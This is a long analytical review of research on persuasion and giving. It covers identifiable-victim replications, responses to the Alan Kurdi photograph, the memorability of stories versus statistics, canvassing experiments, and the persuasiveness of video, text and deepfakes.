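One objection to the replications is that they asked online workers about hypothetical donations, whereas Small and colleagues measured donations of real cash. Participants gave up nothing by choosing a large hypothetical donation. Majumder and colleagues' participants offered about $3 of their $5 on average, and around 36% of those who read about identified American children offered all of it. People who would give all $5 to an anonymous child couldn't give more to a named one, so the $5 limit may have hidden part of an effect.

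This objection is reasonable for Maier and colleagues' replication but weaker for the others. Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, which Majumder and colleagues repeated, also used imaginary money and found the effect. Students in that experiment could name any sum, so the $5 limit might still explain some of the difference. But Hart and colleagues' participants offered, on average, far less than their $50 limit, about $13 in the first study and $8 in the second, and they had some chance of winning the prize.

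Lee and Feeley's results give the objection modest support. When they divided the studies by outcome, only those that measured actual gifts had a statistically significant average effect, at r = 0.08. However, the difference between real and hypothetical outcomes was not significant, and 0.08 is far below the effect Small and colleagues reported.

Online participants may also have been distracted, as Hart and colleagues acknowledge. Someone sitting alone in a student centre with a few minutes to spare probably reads a letter more carefully than someone working through surveys at home. If the effect needs that much attention, it would be of limited use to charities, because people receive their letters along with other post and may not read them closely.

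The most relevant tests use charities' own donors. Lesner and Rasmussen ran one in 2014 with fundraising letters that described either an identifiable victim or statistics, and Hart and colleagues report that responses to the two did not differ. A mailing can miss an effect on readers, because many people throw the letter away unopened. But it measures how the choice of letter affects the money received, which is what a charity needs to know.

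A wider review, published as a working paper in July 2026 by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, reached a similar conclusion about which findings on giving replicate. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports their conclusion that the identifiable victim effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The review may count some of the same studies again, but it is still useful for comparison because other fundraising methods did hold up. Asking people directly, matching their donations and "unit asking" all raised more money. In unit asking, donors first consider what they would give to help one person and then decide how much to give for the whole group. Thinking about one person may therefore help donors work out a sum, even if showing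 that person's face adds nothing.

*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims received less help, a pattern called compassion fade. This conflicts with Majumder and colleagues' result for one child and eight. The meta-analysis draws on more varied evidence, but Lake passes on a warning from the VU Amsterdam team that pooling published studies tends to exaggerate effects, a problem that a single large preregistered experiment doesn't have.

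### Failed replications and untested claims

The claim that a named and photographed child reliably attracts much more money than unnamed children or statistics failed in tests using Rokia's appeal, Kogut and Ritov's appeal for sick children, and Hart and colleagues' matched texts. The claim that identification helps a single victim but not a group also failed. An effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation remains possible. The effect may be larger in particular settings, because the results that Lee and Feeley pooled varied more than chance would explain.

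People did not offer more in response to statistics either. In Majumder and colleagues' experiment, people offered about as much to save one child as to save eight, and Hart and colleagues' participants offered no more for millions of poor mothers than for one. Schelling's puzzle about how people value lives therefore remains, but in a different form. Donors may not favour a single victim, but they also don't seem to give more when more lives are at stake.

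Nobody appears to have repeated the Rokia experiment as Small and colleagues ran it, giving participants cash and an envelope, with a sample large enough to settle the matter. FORRT's atlas lists only Maier and colleagues' attempt, and FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists only Majumder and colleagues' attempt to replicate the other paper, though the atlas may be incomplete. Until someone runs that experiment, a defender of the effect can still argue that real money makes the difference.

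Neither replication team tested Small and Loewenstein's finding about victims who are chosen but not described, and Lee and Feeley left it out of their meta-analysis. The failures to replicate the Rokia result are therefore not direct evidence against this finding, though it also came from small samples.

In *Do Commonalities Foster Altruistic Transfers?*, Wydick, Cassar and colleagues (2026) used larger sums than earlier studies to test whether people give more to children who share their traits. They let 1,712 adults in India, South Africa and the United States give from $100 to two children, "Anika" and "William", and randomly varied whether each child shared the donor's religion, country, favourite hobby and other traits. Shared traits increased giving overall, but less in the United States than in India and South Africa. Because both children always had names, the experiment can't show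 whether naming a child increases giving. The result does fit Majumder and colleagues' finding for Russian children, in which it mattered who the victim was.

None of the experiments on identified victims described here used film or sound. The most vivid appeal was a page of text with a still photograph, which participants saw once. By contrast, people followed Jessica McClure's rescue through two days of news coverage, knowing that she might die before rescuers got her out.

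## The photograph of Alan Kurdi and opinion on refugee policy

On 2 September 2015, a boat carrying Syrian refugees from Turkey towards the Greek island of Kos capsized. Three-year-old Alan Kurdi drowned, along with his mother and brother, and a photojournalist photographed his body lying face down on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw the pictures on social media, and newspapers around the world ran them on their front pages. They are the leading candidate for a case in which images of one victim changed public opinion.

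The case has one advantage over the Rokia experiments, in which Rokia's letter and the statistical letter gave readers different information. The pictures of Alan Kurdi added little to what people could already have known. The Syrian war was in its fifth year, and monitoring groups had regularly published the death toll, which had reached about 250,000.

But we know about these pictures, as we do about Jessica McClure's rescue, because of the response they got. In July 2014 *The New York Times* ran a picture of a child who had died in an Israeli air attack on Gaza, lying in a position similar to Kurdi's, and it did not become a global symbol as his did. A harrowing picture of a dead child is evidently not enough to produce that response.

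### Donations to the Swedish Red Cross

In 2017, the psychologists Slovic, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and Gregory reported on donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees. The fund had opened on 4 August, so they could compare donations before and after the pictures appeared. Their averages exclude single donations of more than a million kronor.

| Period | Average donated per day (Swedish kronor) | Multiple of the week before |
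|---|---|---|
| Week before the pictures | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 |

By the sixth week, the amount donated was no longer significantly different from the week before the pictures. The surge came from many more people giving. The number of donations rose even more steeply than the amount, by over a hundredfold in the first week, so the average gift must have shrunk. Google searches for "Syria" and "refugees" also jumped and then declined, but stayed above their August level through September.

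Monthly donations lasted longer. The number of people signing up to give monthly rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September. Slovic and colleagues report that only 0.02% of these donors had cancelled by January, which can't be right because that is less than one person. They may have meant 2%. Even at 2%, nearly all of these donors were still giving months after the one-off donations had stopped, perhaps because monthly payments continue unless the donor cancels them.

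A 56-fold increase is far larger than any effect in the experiments, where Rokia's appeal at most roughly doubled donations. But everyone in those experiments received an appeal. Few Swedes were giving to this fund in late August, and a week later refugees were the main story in the news. The increase therefore combines the pictures' effect on each viewer with a huge rise in the number of people thinking about refugees.

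People also gave to groups other than the Red Cross. EBA (2016), a Swedish expert group on foreign aid, reported that an unlicensed private initiative called "We do what we can" received five million kronor in two days. EBA named Alan Kurdi's death as one major reason for the surge in giving. The timing makes this plausible, but Heizler and Israeli (2024), in *Does a Tragic Event Affect Different Aspects of Attitudes toward Immigration?*, rightly describe the link between the photograph and the Red Cross donations as circumstantial.

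### Support for admitting refugees

Giving money to refugees is different from wanting the government to admit more of them. Sohlberg, Esaiasson and Martinsson, political scientists in Gothenburg, studied views on refugee policy by surveying the same panel of people several times, so changes between rounds couldn't result from interviewing a different mix of people. They also ran experiments within the surveys to test how seeing the picture again affected people.

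In September, the picture increased support for a more liberal refugee policy on both the left and the right. By October, people's reactions to it depended on their political ideology. The researchers suggest that people first reacted with compassion, then relied on their existing politics once they had time to consider what a liberal policy would involve.

The experiments are the strongest evidence that the picture itself had an effect. But 95% of respondents said they had already seen it, so the experiments could test only the effect of a reminder, which may be smaller than the effect of seeing the picture for the first time. The experiments also cannot show why the effect changed between September and October, because by October people had had more time to think and the news had changed.

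*Visual Portrayals of People in Need* also reports that ideology strongly moderated the effect of images, based on three experiments with over 4,500 people in Sweden, Britain and the United States. Each participant saw one of 25 press images from the Syrian refugee crisis, according to the researchers' post for the LSE. Some images showed children or visibly distressed adults, and others showed able-bodied men. Liberals were similarly sympathetic across these depictions, so a campaigner who picks the most pitiful image may gain little among them.

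Heizler and Israeli looked for an effect in Portugal, where the European Social Survey was already interviewing people when Alan Kurdi died. They compared 231 people interviewed between 10 June and the end of August with 251 interviewed between 3 September and 5 October. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Attitude | Change after the drowning (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
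|---|---|---|
| Opposition to admitting immigrants | −0.24 | −0.43 to −0.05 |
| Belief that immigrants harm the economy, safety or culture | +0.12 | −0.05 to 0.29 |
| Demand that immigrants have skills, education and so on | −0.09 | −0.25 to 0.07 |

Opposition fell by about as much as the researchers associate with seven extra years of education. People were also less likely to object to having an immigrant of another race or ethnicity as a boss or in-law, though this result was barely statistically significant.

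Their beliefs about the consequences of immigration did not improve and, if anything, became slightly more negative. The gap between the first two rows is probably too large to be due to chance. So the Portuguese seem to have become more willing to let immigrants in without becoming less worried about the consequences.

*The identifiable victim effect and public opinion toward immigration* (Heizler and Israeli, 2021), an earlier analysis of the Portuguese survey, found that the change lasted a little over a month before opposition returned to its previous level. Swedish donations took about as long to subside, but the Portuguese estimate is rough because there were so few interviews per week.

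### Separating the picture from the news

In a before-and-after comparison, any other change between the two dates can look like an effect of the photograph. Heizler and Israeli therefore checked that the two groups were similar in characteristics such as age and education. They also found no change in attitudes towards gay people, which makes it less likely that the later group was simply more liberal. They found no effect when they treated 20 June as the date of the drowning, so opinion was probably not already changing before the drowning.

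None of these checks can rule out the influence of other news about refugees. Heizler and Israeli wrote that they knew of no other relevant event in Portugal or Europe during the period, but that is hard to accept. A few days before the drowning, Angela Merkel had defended Germany's decision to welcome Syrians, saying "wir schaffen das" ("we can do this"). Within a week of the drowning, crowds in Germany were cheering as trains full of refugees arrived. On 22 September, European Union ministers approved a plan to relocate 120,000 people across the continent.

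The timing of the interviews makes this worse. Only about 40 of the later interviews took place in the first half of September, so most of the "after" group had lived through at least two weeks of this news. Heizler and Israeli repeated the analysis with a slightly narrower range of dates and got mostly similar but less statistically certain results. That range still included the relocation decision.

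Some of those events may have been consequences of the picture, which politicians in several countries mentioned when they called for action. If the picture changed what leaders did, and their actions then changed public opinion, it had a real but indirect effect. The survey can't distinguish that effect from the vivid image directly persuading the people who saw it.

Heizler and Israeli's best answer to this problem is a comparison with April 2015, when about 1,200 people drowned in the Mediterranean within a week and Portuguese opinion did not detectably change. They concluded that one identified child could affect the public in a way that more than a thousand statistical victims did not.

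If Portuguese coverage resembled Scandinavian coverage, its tone may not explain the contrast. ScanPub (2017) analyzed 416 items from eight Scandinavian newspapers, which took a more humanitarian perspective in both April and September than they did later. But the two events differed in many ways besides identification. The September event involved a small child, produced an extraordinary picture and came just as Germany was opening its border. With only two events, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

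Other events also make it hard to explain why sympathy faded. In October there were arson attacks on asylum centres in Sweden and a racist stabbing attack at a school near Gothenburg, and Tent (2015) described the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats as surging in the polls. In November the government sharply tightened its refugee policy. *Regaining control?* found that Swedish border controls briefly reduced public opposition to immigration, so a survey that autumn could find friendlier attitudes because the government had become stricter.

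### News about one person and news about the problem

Experiments on news reports avoid these problems because researchers decide who reads or watches what. Many compare what the political scientist Shanto Iyengar called "episodic" news, which covers an issue through one person or event, with "thematic" news, which gives background and statistics. Springer and Harwood (2015) note that researchers generally find that episodic news is more engaging.

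Iyengar argued in 1991 that news coverage focused on one person can weaken support for government action. Viewers may respond to a report on one unemployed man by asking why he can't find a job, but they are more likely to ask what the government should do if the report covers factory closures across a region. In his work on poverty, people supported welfare more after news about poverty in general than after a story about one poor person.

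Hart and colleagues describe a similar result from Hart's earlier research on climate change. People who read a story about many threatened polar bears were more supportive of climate policy than people who read about one bear. The two groups did not differ in their willingness to make changes in their own lives, such as installing efficient lighting. Iyengar's explanation can't account for this result, because readers wouldn't blame a polar bear for melting ice. Perhaps a story about one animal makes the problem seem smaller.

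*Framing Persuasive Appeals* (Gross, 2008) reports two experiments on the role of emotion. Participants read a newspaper column about mandatory minimum sentences, which force judges to impose at least a set punishment. Every version of the column opposed these sentences, but some told the story of a woman who had received a harsh sentence, while another discussed the policy in general.

The woman's story aroused more emotion, and readers who felt more sympathy and pity were more opposed to mandatory sentences. But once Gross took this emotional route into account, the general column was the more persuasive one. A single case can thus have two opposing effects:

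total effect on opinion = effect through sympathy + effect through everything else

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sympathy for the woman raises readers' agreement by 3 points on a 100-point scale, but that learning less about how the law works or concluding that she made bad choices lowers it by 5. Readers then feel more sympathy but agree 2 points less. If the loss were 1 point instead of 5, the story would raise agreement by 2 points, so the theory doesn't predict that single cases always backfire.

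Gross's experiments also did not establish how large each part is. She could randomly assign which column people read, but not how much sympathy they felt. Readers who pitied the woman may already have disliked harsh sentences, in which case the calculation overstates the effect of sympathy.

Hart and colleagues expected one victim to attract more donations and many victims to attract more support for policy, but their experiments showed neither pattern. In the second experiment, policy support differed by about 0.07 standard deviations between the one-girl and many-girls texts, small enough that a true difference much above 0.2 in either direction is unlikely. This is evidence against the idea that focusing on one person generally causes a large drop in policy support, although the proposals concerned food and shelter for people in need, not the welfare debates that Iyengar studied.

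These findings may conflict because people respond differently depending on whether the person in the story resembles them. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014) suggest that accounting for this should make the results more consistent. The public response to Alan Kurdi's death fits this explanation. A Human Rights Watch director who helped spread the pictures asked people to imagine the boy was their own child, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, said he was moved "as a father".

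Hart and colleagues' first experiment offers it less support. They described the mothers as either American or Kenyan, and the effect of the number of victims did not depend on the country. Support for helping American mothers was much higher overall, by about 0.86 standard deviations. But participants were also judging different laws, and spending on poor Americans may be more popular than spending on poor Kenyans, so this difference doesn't show that an American face is more persuasive.

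Seeing individuals can still change how people think about a group. In *Refugees in the media*, published in The Conversation, researchers describe showing people photographs of either large crowds of refugees or a few identifiable ones. Those who saw crowds thought refugees less capable of feelings such as tenderness and guilt, which the researchers treat as a sign of dehumanisation. This may affect how people treat refugees, but it is not a measure of which policies they support.

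### Why sympathy may not become policy support

A Portuguese voter could grieve for Alan Kurdi and want to admit more people like him while still expecting immigrants to take jobs. At first, the grief may have outweighed the worry about jobs. The worry remained after the grief faded, which would explain why opposition returned to its earlier level.

Blame matters too. Few people could hold a three-year-old responsible for his own death, so his case largely avoids the problem Iyengar described, though some people online blamed his father for taking the family on the boat. An adult refugee who had chosen to make the journey would probably have been blamed more.

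Donating is also easier than settling on a policy. A donor can give 100 kronor and expect it to do some good, while someone who supports admitting more refugees has to consider how many to admit, who will house them and whether other countries will do their share. The Conversation's *How much power can one image actually have?* (2017) observes that people may stop caring when the available ways to help seem too narrow or ineffective.

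People who care about refugees may also want limits. The Local reported that Sohlberg, Esaiasson and Martinsson thought the Swedish government's turn to a stricter policy probably kept public trust in institutions steady. *Regaining control?* likewise found that attitudes became friendlier after border restrictions, and that political trust and the sense that the government was in control rose too. If people do want limits, a campaign for refugees might gain more from convincing them that the system works than from showing them another tragedy.

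Finally, the same feeling that something must be done can lead people to support different policies. One person might conclude from Alan Kurdi's death that Europe should offer refugees a safe route, and another that it should stop the boats from setting out. In September 2015, European leaders cited his death when they called for countries to take in more refugees. By March 2016, they were citing it to justify an agreement with Turkey that effectively closed the route his family had tried to take.

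## Stories and statistics remembered a day later

The response to Alan Kurdi's photograph faded within weeks, but people forget plain information too, and perhaps faster. Most of the experiments on vivid messages and charity appeals measured people's responses straight away, so they would have missed any advantage that vivid messages gain over time.

The best evidence for such a delayed advantage comes from a study of product reviews. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) gave people either a story or a statistic and asked them for an estimate, first that day and again a day later.

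### The product-review task

The 985 participants considered three imaginary products, such as a restaurant, that had each received a number of reviews. Each review was either positive or negative, and participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen one would be positive. Accurate answers improved their odds of winning $30. They knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so the sensible starting estimate was 50%.

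Participants then got a statistic about one product, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. They got a story about another, which gave the verdict of a single random review and described the reviewer's experience in six or seven sentences. In one story, a rude waiter serves a customer called Justin stale fish, and Justin decides never to return. Participants got neither a statistic nor a story about the remaining product.

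Because a story and a statistic contain different information, Graeber and colleagues looked at how participants' estimates changed overnight. Any difference in content should already affect the first estimate, and participants learned nothing new before the second, so the change must come from memory.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from 50%, at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
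| Average shift from 50%, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect left | 27% | 68% |
| Participants who recalled what kind of information they got and whether it was positive | 27% | 61% |

The version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports the same pattern, with statistics losing 73% of their effect and stories 32%.

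One exclusion rule probably exaggerates the contrast a little. The researchers dropped people who moved their estimate in the wrong direction after seeing a statistic, but had no such rule for stories, which makes statistics look stronger on the first day. The rule can't explain why stories were nearly 7 points ahead on the second day.

### A worked example

The average effect of statistics could have shrunk because everyone drifted back towards 50%, or because some people forgot the statistic entirely. Graeber and colleagues found mostly the second. People who correctly recalled the information gave nearly the same estimates as before, on average, while the rest went back to about 50%. That suggests a simple approximation:

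average shift a day later = share who remember × average shift at once

For statistics, this gives 0.27 × 20.6 = 5.6 points, which is what the researchers observed. For stories, it gives 11.2 points, slightly less than the observed 12.3.

Suppose one group learns that 1 of 8 sampled reviews of a restaurant was positive, and another reads Justin's story, a single negative review. If the restaurant has many reviews and every share of positive ones is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of that share is (positive reviews seen + 1) ÷ (reviews seen + 2). This gives 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, for the first group. For the second, it gives 1 ÷ 3, or 33%, if readers count only Justin's verdict and ignore what he says about the fish.

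| | Average estimate at once | A day later | Average a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20% | 27 people still say 20%, 73 say 50% | 42% |
| Story | 33% | 61 people still say 33%, 39 say 50% | 40% |

The statistic moved people by 30 points at first and the story by 17, but by the next day the story's effect was slightly larger. At these rates of forgetting, a statistic's initial effect must be about 2.3 times a story's for the two to be equal after a day.

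### Why people forget the statistic

Graeber and colleagues explain the difference by how people search their memories. A question about the restaurant brings to mind anything that resembles the memory of reading about it, including memories of the other products. These compete with the right one, which psychologists call interference. In a simplified form of their model:

chance of recalling the right memory = 1 ÷ (1 + total similarity of the competing memories)

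Similarity runs from 0, for memories with nothing in common, to 1, for identical ones. A number adds little to the bare memory of having answered a question about a product, so it is easy to confuse with the others. If two competing memories each have a similarity of 0.8, the chance of recalling the right one is 1 ÷ 2.6, or 38%. Stale fish and a rude waiter make Justin's story more distinctive. With similarities of 0.2, the chance rises to 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71%. (The similarity figures are invented.)

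If this is right, adding products should damage memory for statistics more than memory for stories. The researchers tested this with another 1,018 people.

| Products in the survey | Recalled the story | Recalled the statistic | Story's effect lost in a day | Statistic's effect lost in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 54% | 5.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 3 | 75% | 21% | 9.1 points | 13.8 points |
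| 6 | 70% | 11% | 5.5 points | 18.9 points |

With one product, the effects of stories and statistics faded almost equally. In the older laboratory research, people often read a single message, so the experimenters might have found little advantage for the vivid version even if they had waited a day. Someone scrolling through hundreds of posts is closer to the six-product condition.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked some participants to imagine a typical review that would fit the statistic. This gave them no new information and barely affected their first estimates, but the statistic's effect then fell by 10.5 points overnight instead of 14.7. A campaigner with good statistics could therefore help people remember them by adding an example.

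It is less clear how much recall improves when a story's details match the question, as when a question about a restaurant brings sushi to mind. In 2022 Graeber and colleagues found little evidence that this helps, but the published version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* concludes that people recall a story more often when its content resembles the prompt.

### Detail matters more than emotion

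The stories in the main experiment varied in how emotional they were. Some matched the reviewer's verdict throughout, as Justin's did, while others mixed good and bad points or described the visit neutrally. Participants recalled 61% of the consistent stories, 55% of the mixed ones and 49% of the neutral ones, compared with 27% of the statistics. Since even the neutral stories were much more memorable than the statistics, most of the advantage seems to come from concrete, distinctive detail, which is only one part of vividness. The experiment offers little support for the idea that a message has to be moving to be remembered.

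Stories can also lose their advantage when people read several at once. In one experiment, every participant read a positive story about a bar and negative stories about a café and a restaurant. The bar story's effect fell from 18.7 points to 4.4 in a day, about as steeply as the effect of statistics fell in the main experiment. When all three stories were about interior design, the effect fell from 21.3 points to 1.3.

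This finding may not apply to a stream of near-identical videos, like those from accounts that post one crying soldier after another. The bar story was competing with stories that pointed the other way, so anyone who mixed them up would have moved in the wrong direction. If every video carries the same message, it hardly matters which one a viewer remembers. In a separate experiment with about 1,500 people, information lasted slightly better when the information about other products pointed the same way.

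### Stories that survive a correction

An immediate test can also miss what happens when someone learns that a story was false. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on an imaginary company, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons. They then told participants whether the verdict was really about a different company. If it was, participants should have ignored it. Those who had seen only the verdict still moved their estimates 1.3 points in its direction, and those who had also read the reasons moved theirs 4.2 points.

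Forgetting doesn't explain the effect, because the correction came within minutes and a reminder on the same screen did not remove the effect. The comparison also avoids the usual problem of one version giving more information than the other, since neither contained any information about the company.

Tone may matter more here than it does for memory. When Musolff and colleagues used neutral stories, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that a story's slant drives the effect. That is plausible, but the margin of error on the 0.9-point estimate just about reaches the 2.4-point gap they found for slanted text. Either way, 3 points is a small effect on a subject nobody had views about.

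### From restaurant reviews to political opinions

The review experiment measured beliefs about a quantity. Political attitudes may work differently, because people don't have to remember why they hold them. Someone who decides to support a more generous refugee policy after reading about a drowned child can still support it after forgetting the article. In the review task, only 1.5% of participants mentioned their earlier estimate when asked what they remembered, so most seem to have worked out a new answer from whatever came to mind. If political opinions are easier to remember than estimates about imaginary restaurants, forgetting the evidence should matter less, whether the message was plain or vivid.

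People also start with opinions about politics, so a voter who forgets a statistic goes back to their earlier opinion, not to 50% as the participants did. The voter may also have resisted the message in the first place.

The link to politics is stronger for factual beliefs. In a policy brief on the experiments, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) give the example of news outlets that reported individual cases of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election, although such cases were rare. A viewer might remember one of those cases long after forgetting how few there were. The researchers also advise persuaders to use statistics when the audience will act soon and stories when it will act later.

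If a story kept losing a third of its effect every day, only about 6% would be left after a week. Forgetting usually slows down, so more would probably remain, but a one-day experiment can't show how much would be left by an election months away.

### What pooled studies add

Meta-analyses comparing stories with statistics have had mixed results. An early one by Allen et al. covered 15 investigations and found statistics slightly more persuasive (r = 0.10, or about d = 0.20). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015) found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while narratives influenced intentions more. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) likewise found that narratives raised intentions and people's sense of risk, while the influence of statistics on attitudes depended more on other factors.

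Some larger figures for narratives don't measure their advantage over statistics. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, reported that exposure to a narrative had a correlation of 0.17 with beliefs and 0.19 with attitudes. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found mixed evidence on whether narratives did better than statistics, though they did better than other kinds of comparison message.

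These results fit the first day of the review experiment, when statistics were slightly ahead. Narratives' advantage in influencing intentions is harder to explain by memory alone and may have more to do with feelings.

Studies that test people again later are more relevant, and pooled results from 14 of them only partly support the memory account. A single narrative message affected attitudes and intentions more than a non-narrative one, both immediately and after a delay. But there was no difference for beliefs, where Graeber and colleagues found their gap. This may be because participants read only one message, so little else competed with it in memory.

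### Stories told on the doorstep

The best-known evidence that stories can change political attitudes for months comes from door-to-door canvassing. In an experiment published in 2020, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman compared two kinds of conversation about unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers gave voters the same arguments in both, but in one they also exchanged personal stories with voters nonjudgmentally. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, while the conversations with stories reduced hostile attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, an effect that lasted at least four months.

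That is much longer than a day, and the outcome includes views on policy. But when they exchange stories, the voter talks too and the canvasser listens without criticising, which could make the voter less defensive. So the lasting effect might have come from the conversation rather than the story.

Broockman and Kalla later tested this with Erik Santoro and Roni Porat in an experiment published in 2025. In video calls, they independently varied whether the persuader told a story about an immigrant and whether the persuader listened well. The story changed attitudes, and the change was still detectable five weeks later. Good listening made people like the persuader more but did not make them more persuaded.

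So the story itself probably caused much of the effect, although a stranger who tells it in a ten-minute conversation gets far more attention than a clip on a phone. It is less certain that memory explains why the effect lasted, since a voter could have changed their mind during the call and kept the new opinion after forgetting the story.

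## Real and fabricated video compared with text

In Broockman and Kalla's video calls, voters could see and hear the person telling the story. The experiment shows that the story mattered, but it didn't test whether a written version would have worked as well. Many people assume it wouldn't, because they trust what they can see. Much of the fear of deepfakes, videos in which software makes people appear to say or do things they never said or did, is based on the same assumption.

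### The same message as film and as a transcript

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption on real footage in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips. Forty-eight were professionally made political ads on subjects such as climate change and the minimum wage. The other 24 were popular YouTube videos about COVID-19, including a news clip of Donald Trump discussing testing rates and a demonstration of handwashing.

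For each of three or four messages, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript or get nothing. The transcript reproduced every spoken word and described the main visuals, so the clip and the text carried nearly the same information, unlike the two letters in the Rokia experiment.

Participants then answered separate questions about belief and agreement. For example, after a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, they rated how sure they were that Sanders had really said this and how much they agreed with him. Participants who were shown nothing answered only the question about agreement.

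| Difference in standard deviations (95% interval) | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against text | 0.26 (0.23 to 0.30) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |
| Agreement with the message, video against text | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.16) |
| Agreement with the message, text against nothing | 0.07 (0.04 to 0.11) | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |
| Willingness to share the message, video against text | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.10) | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.12) |
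| Interest in learning more, video against text | 0.01 (−0.01 to 0.04) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |

Compared with text, video made people noticeably more confident that the event had happened, but it had a much smaller advantage in changing their opinions. This held for old and young people, supporters of both parties, and those who knew a lot or a little about politics.

The pattern also seemed to hold for every clip. Across all 72 clips, video's largest advantage over text in agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief. But each clip had only about 120 responses per condition, and the statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, so one exceptionally persuasive video could have gone unnoticed.

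The effect on agreement is smaller than the effect on belief partly because political opinions are hard to change by any means. Most Americans already have an opinion about who should pay for college, but few care whether Sanders made a particular speech. Almost any message would therefore change beliefs about the speech more easily than opinions about college funding.

### A small effect that video roughly doubles

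Wittenberg and colleagues call video's advantage minimal, which is fair if the question is how far one clip moves one viewer. But the transcripts didn't move people far either. Adding the two rows on agreement gives a rough figure for video compared with no message at all:

effect of video = effect of text + extra effect of video over text

The total effect of video is 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15 standard deviations for the political ads and 0.14 + 0.11 = 0.25 for the COVID-19 clips. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, an ad's transcript would move the average reader by about 2 points, and the ad itself would move the average viewer by about 4.

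Compared with text, video doubled the effect of the ads and increased the effect of the COVID-19 clips by about 80%. If the two cost the same, a campaign should choose video. But a change of 4 points is too small to suggest that a single video can transform a viewer's politics.

The extra effect of 0.08 to 0.11 is smaller than 0.17, the more cautious estimate from the laboratory experiments on vividness. The smaller estimate is a better guide to politics, because nearly all of those experiments were about products or health, and this study had more participants than all 43 experiments combined.

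Even so, the true advantage of video could be smaller or larger. Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overestimated it because they compared video with a transcript that included descriptions of the pictures. Such a transcript is dull to read, and a good newspaper column making the same case would probably persuade more people.

On the other hand, they admitted only participants who had correctly answered questions about a test clip, to make sure that participants could and would watch. On a phone, the same people might watch a video and scroll past an article. Wittenberg's 2023 dissertation, *Is the Medium Still the Message?*, found that political videos attracted more interest on social media than news articles did. But when she let people in an experiment choose what to read, watch and share, they did not consistently prefer video.

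### The difference after several days

A vivid message could also gain an advantage later, as stories did over statistics in the product-review experiment. Wittenberg tested this by questioning more than 2,000 Americans immediately and again several days later, as Zimmerman (2023) describes in *Analyzing pathways to persuasion*. Video and text changed policy opinions about equally at both times, and both effects faded slightly. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) likewise estimate in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one short article or clip can last up to a week.

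The lack of an immediate difference doesn't contradict the earlier result. Detecting an advantage of 0.08 would take about 2,450 people per group if each person rated one message, or fewer if each rated several. The follow-up is better evidence against a large delayed advantage, because a gap like the one between stories and statistics would probably have shown up.

Stories had longer-lasting effects, but video did not. One likely reason is that the transcripts contained the same people, events and details as the films. If people mainly remember those details, adding moving pictures may not help much. Alternatively, people may have remembered their new opinion without needing to recall the message.

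### Fabricated scandals

All of those clips were authentic. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger made new deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. They found that the deepfakes were about as credible as the same falsehoods in text or audio.

*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, WashU, describes how 5,724 people scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed in autumn 2020 with real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack ad or nothing false.

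The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. People thought slightly worse of Warren after the video than after the audio or text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The deepfake did not do significantly more damage than the attack ad, either.

This seems to conflict with Wittenberg and colleagues' finding that people believed video more than text. The deepfakes may have had visible flaws, which raised doubts that cancelled out the usual trust in video. The written story also looked like a news item, which people may trust more than a transcript.

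Suppose flaws in the video were the whole explanation, and a flawless video would have had the 0.26 standard deviation advantage over text that Wittenberg and colleagues measured for real ads. If belief followed a bell curve, the flawless video would have deceived about 52% of people, compared with 42% for the text. This is only an illustration, but a gap of ten percentage points would matter for a fake that reached millions.

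In their second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked the same people to pick out the fakes from eight news videos. Even the most politically knowledgeable got only about 60% right. Success depended heavily on what the video showed. While 89% correctly called a clip of Trump announcing his resignation a fake, only 21% spotted a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan.

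Lucas concludes that a fake becomes less credible as the event it depicts becomes more controversial. That is plausible, but the clips also differed in quality, and people had an unusually good reason to doubt that Trump had resigned, since he was still president. Lucas's conclusion suggests that the more damaging a fake scandal would be, the harder it is for a forger to make people believe it.

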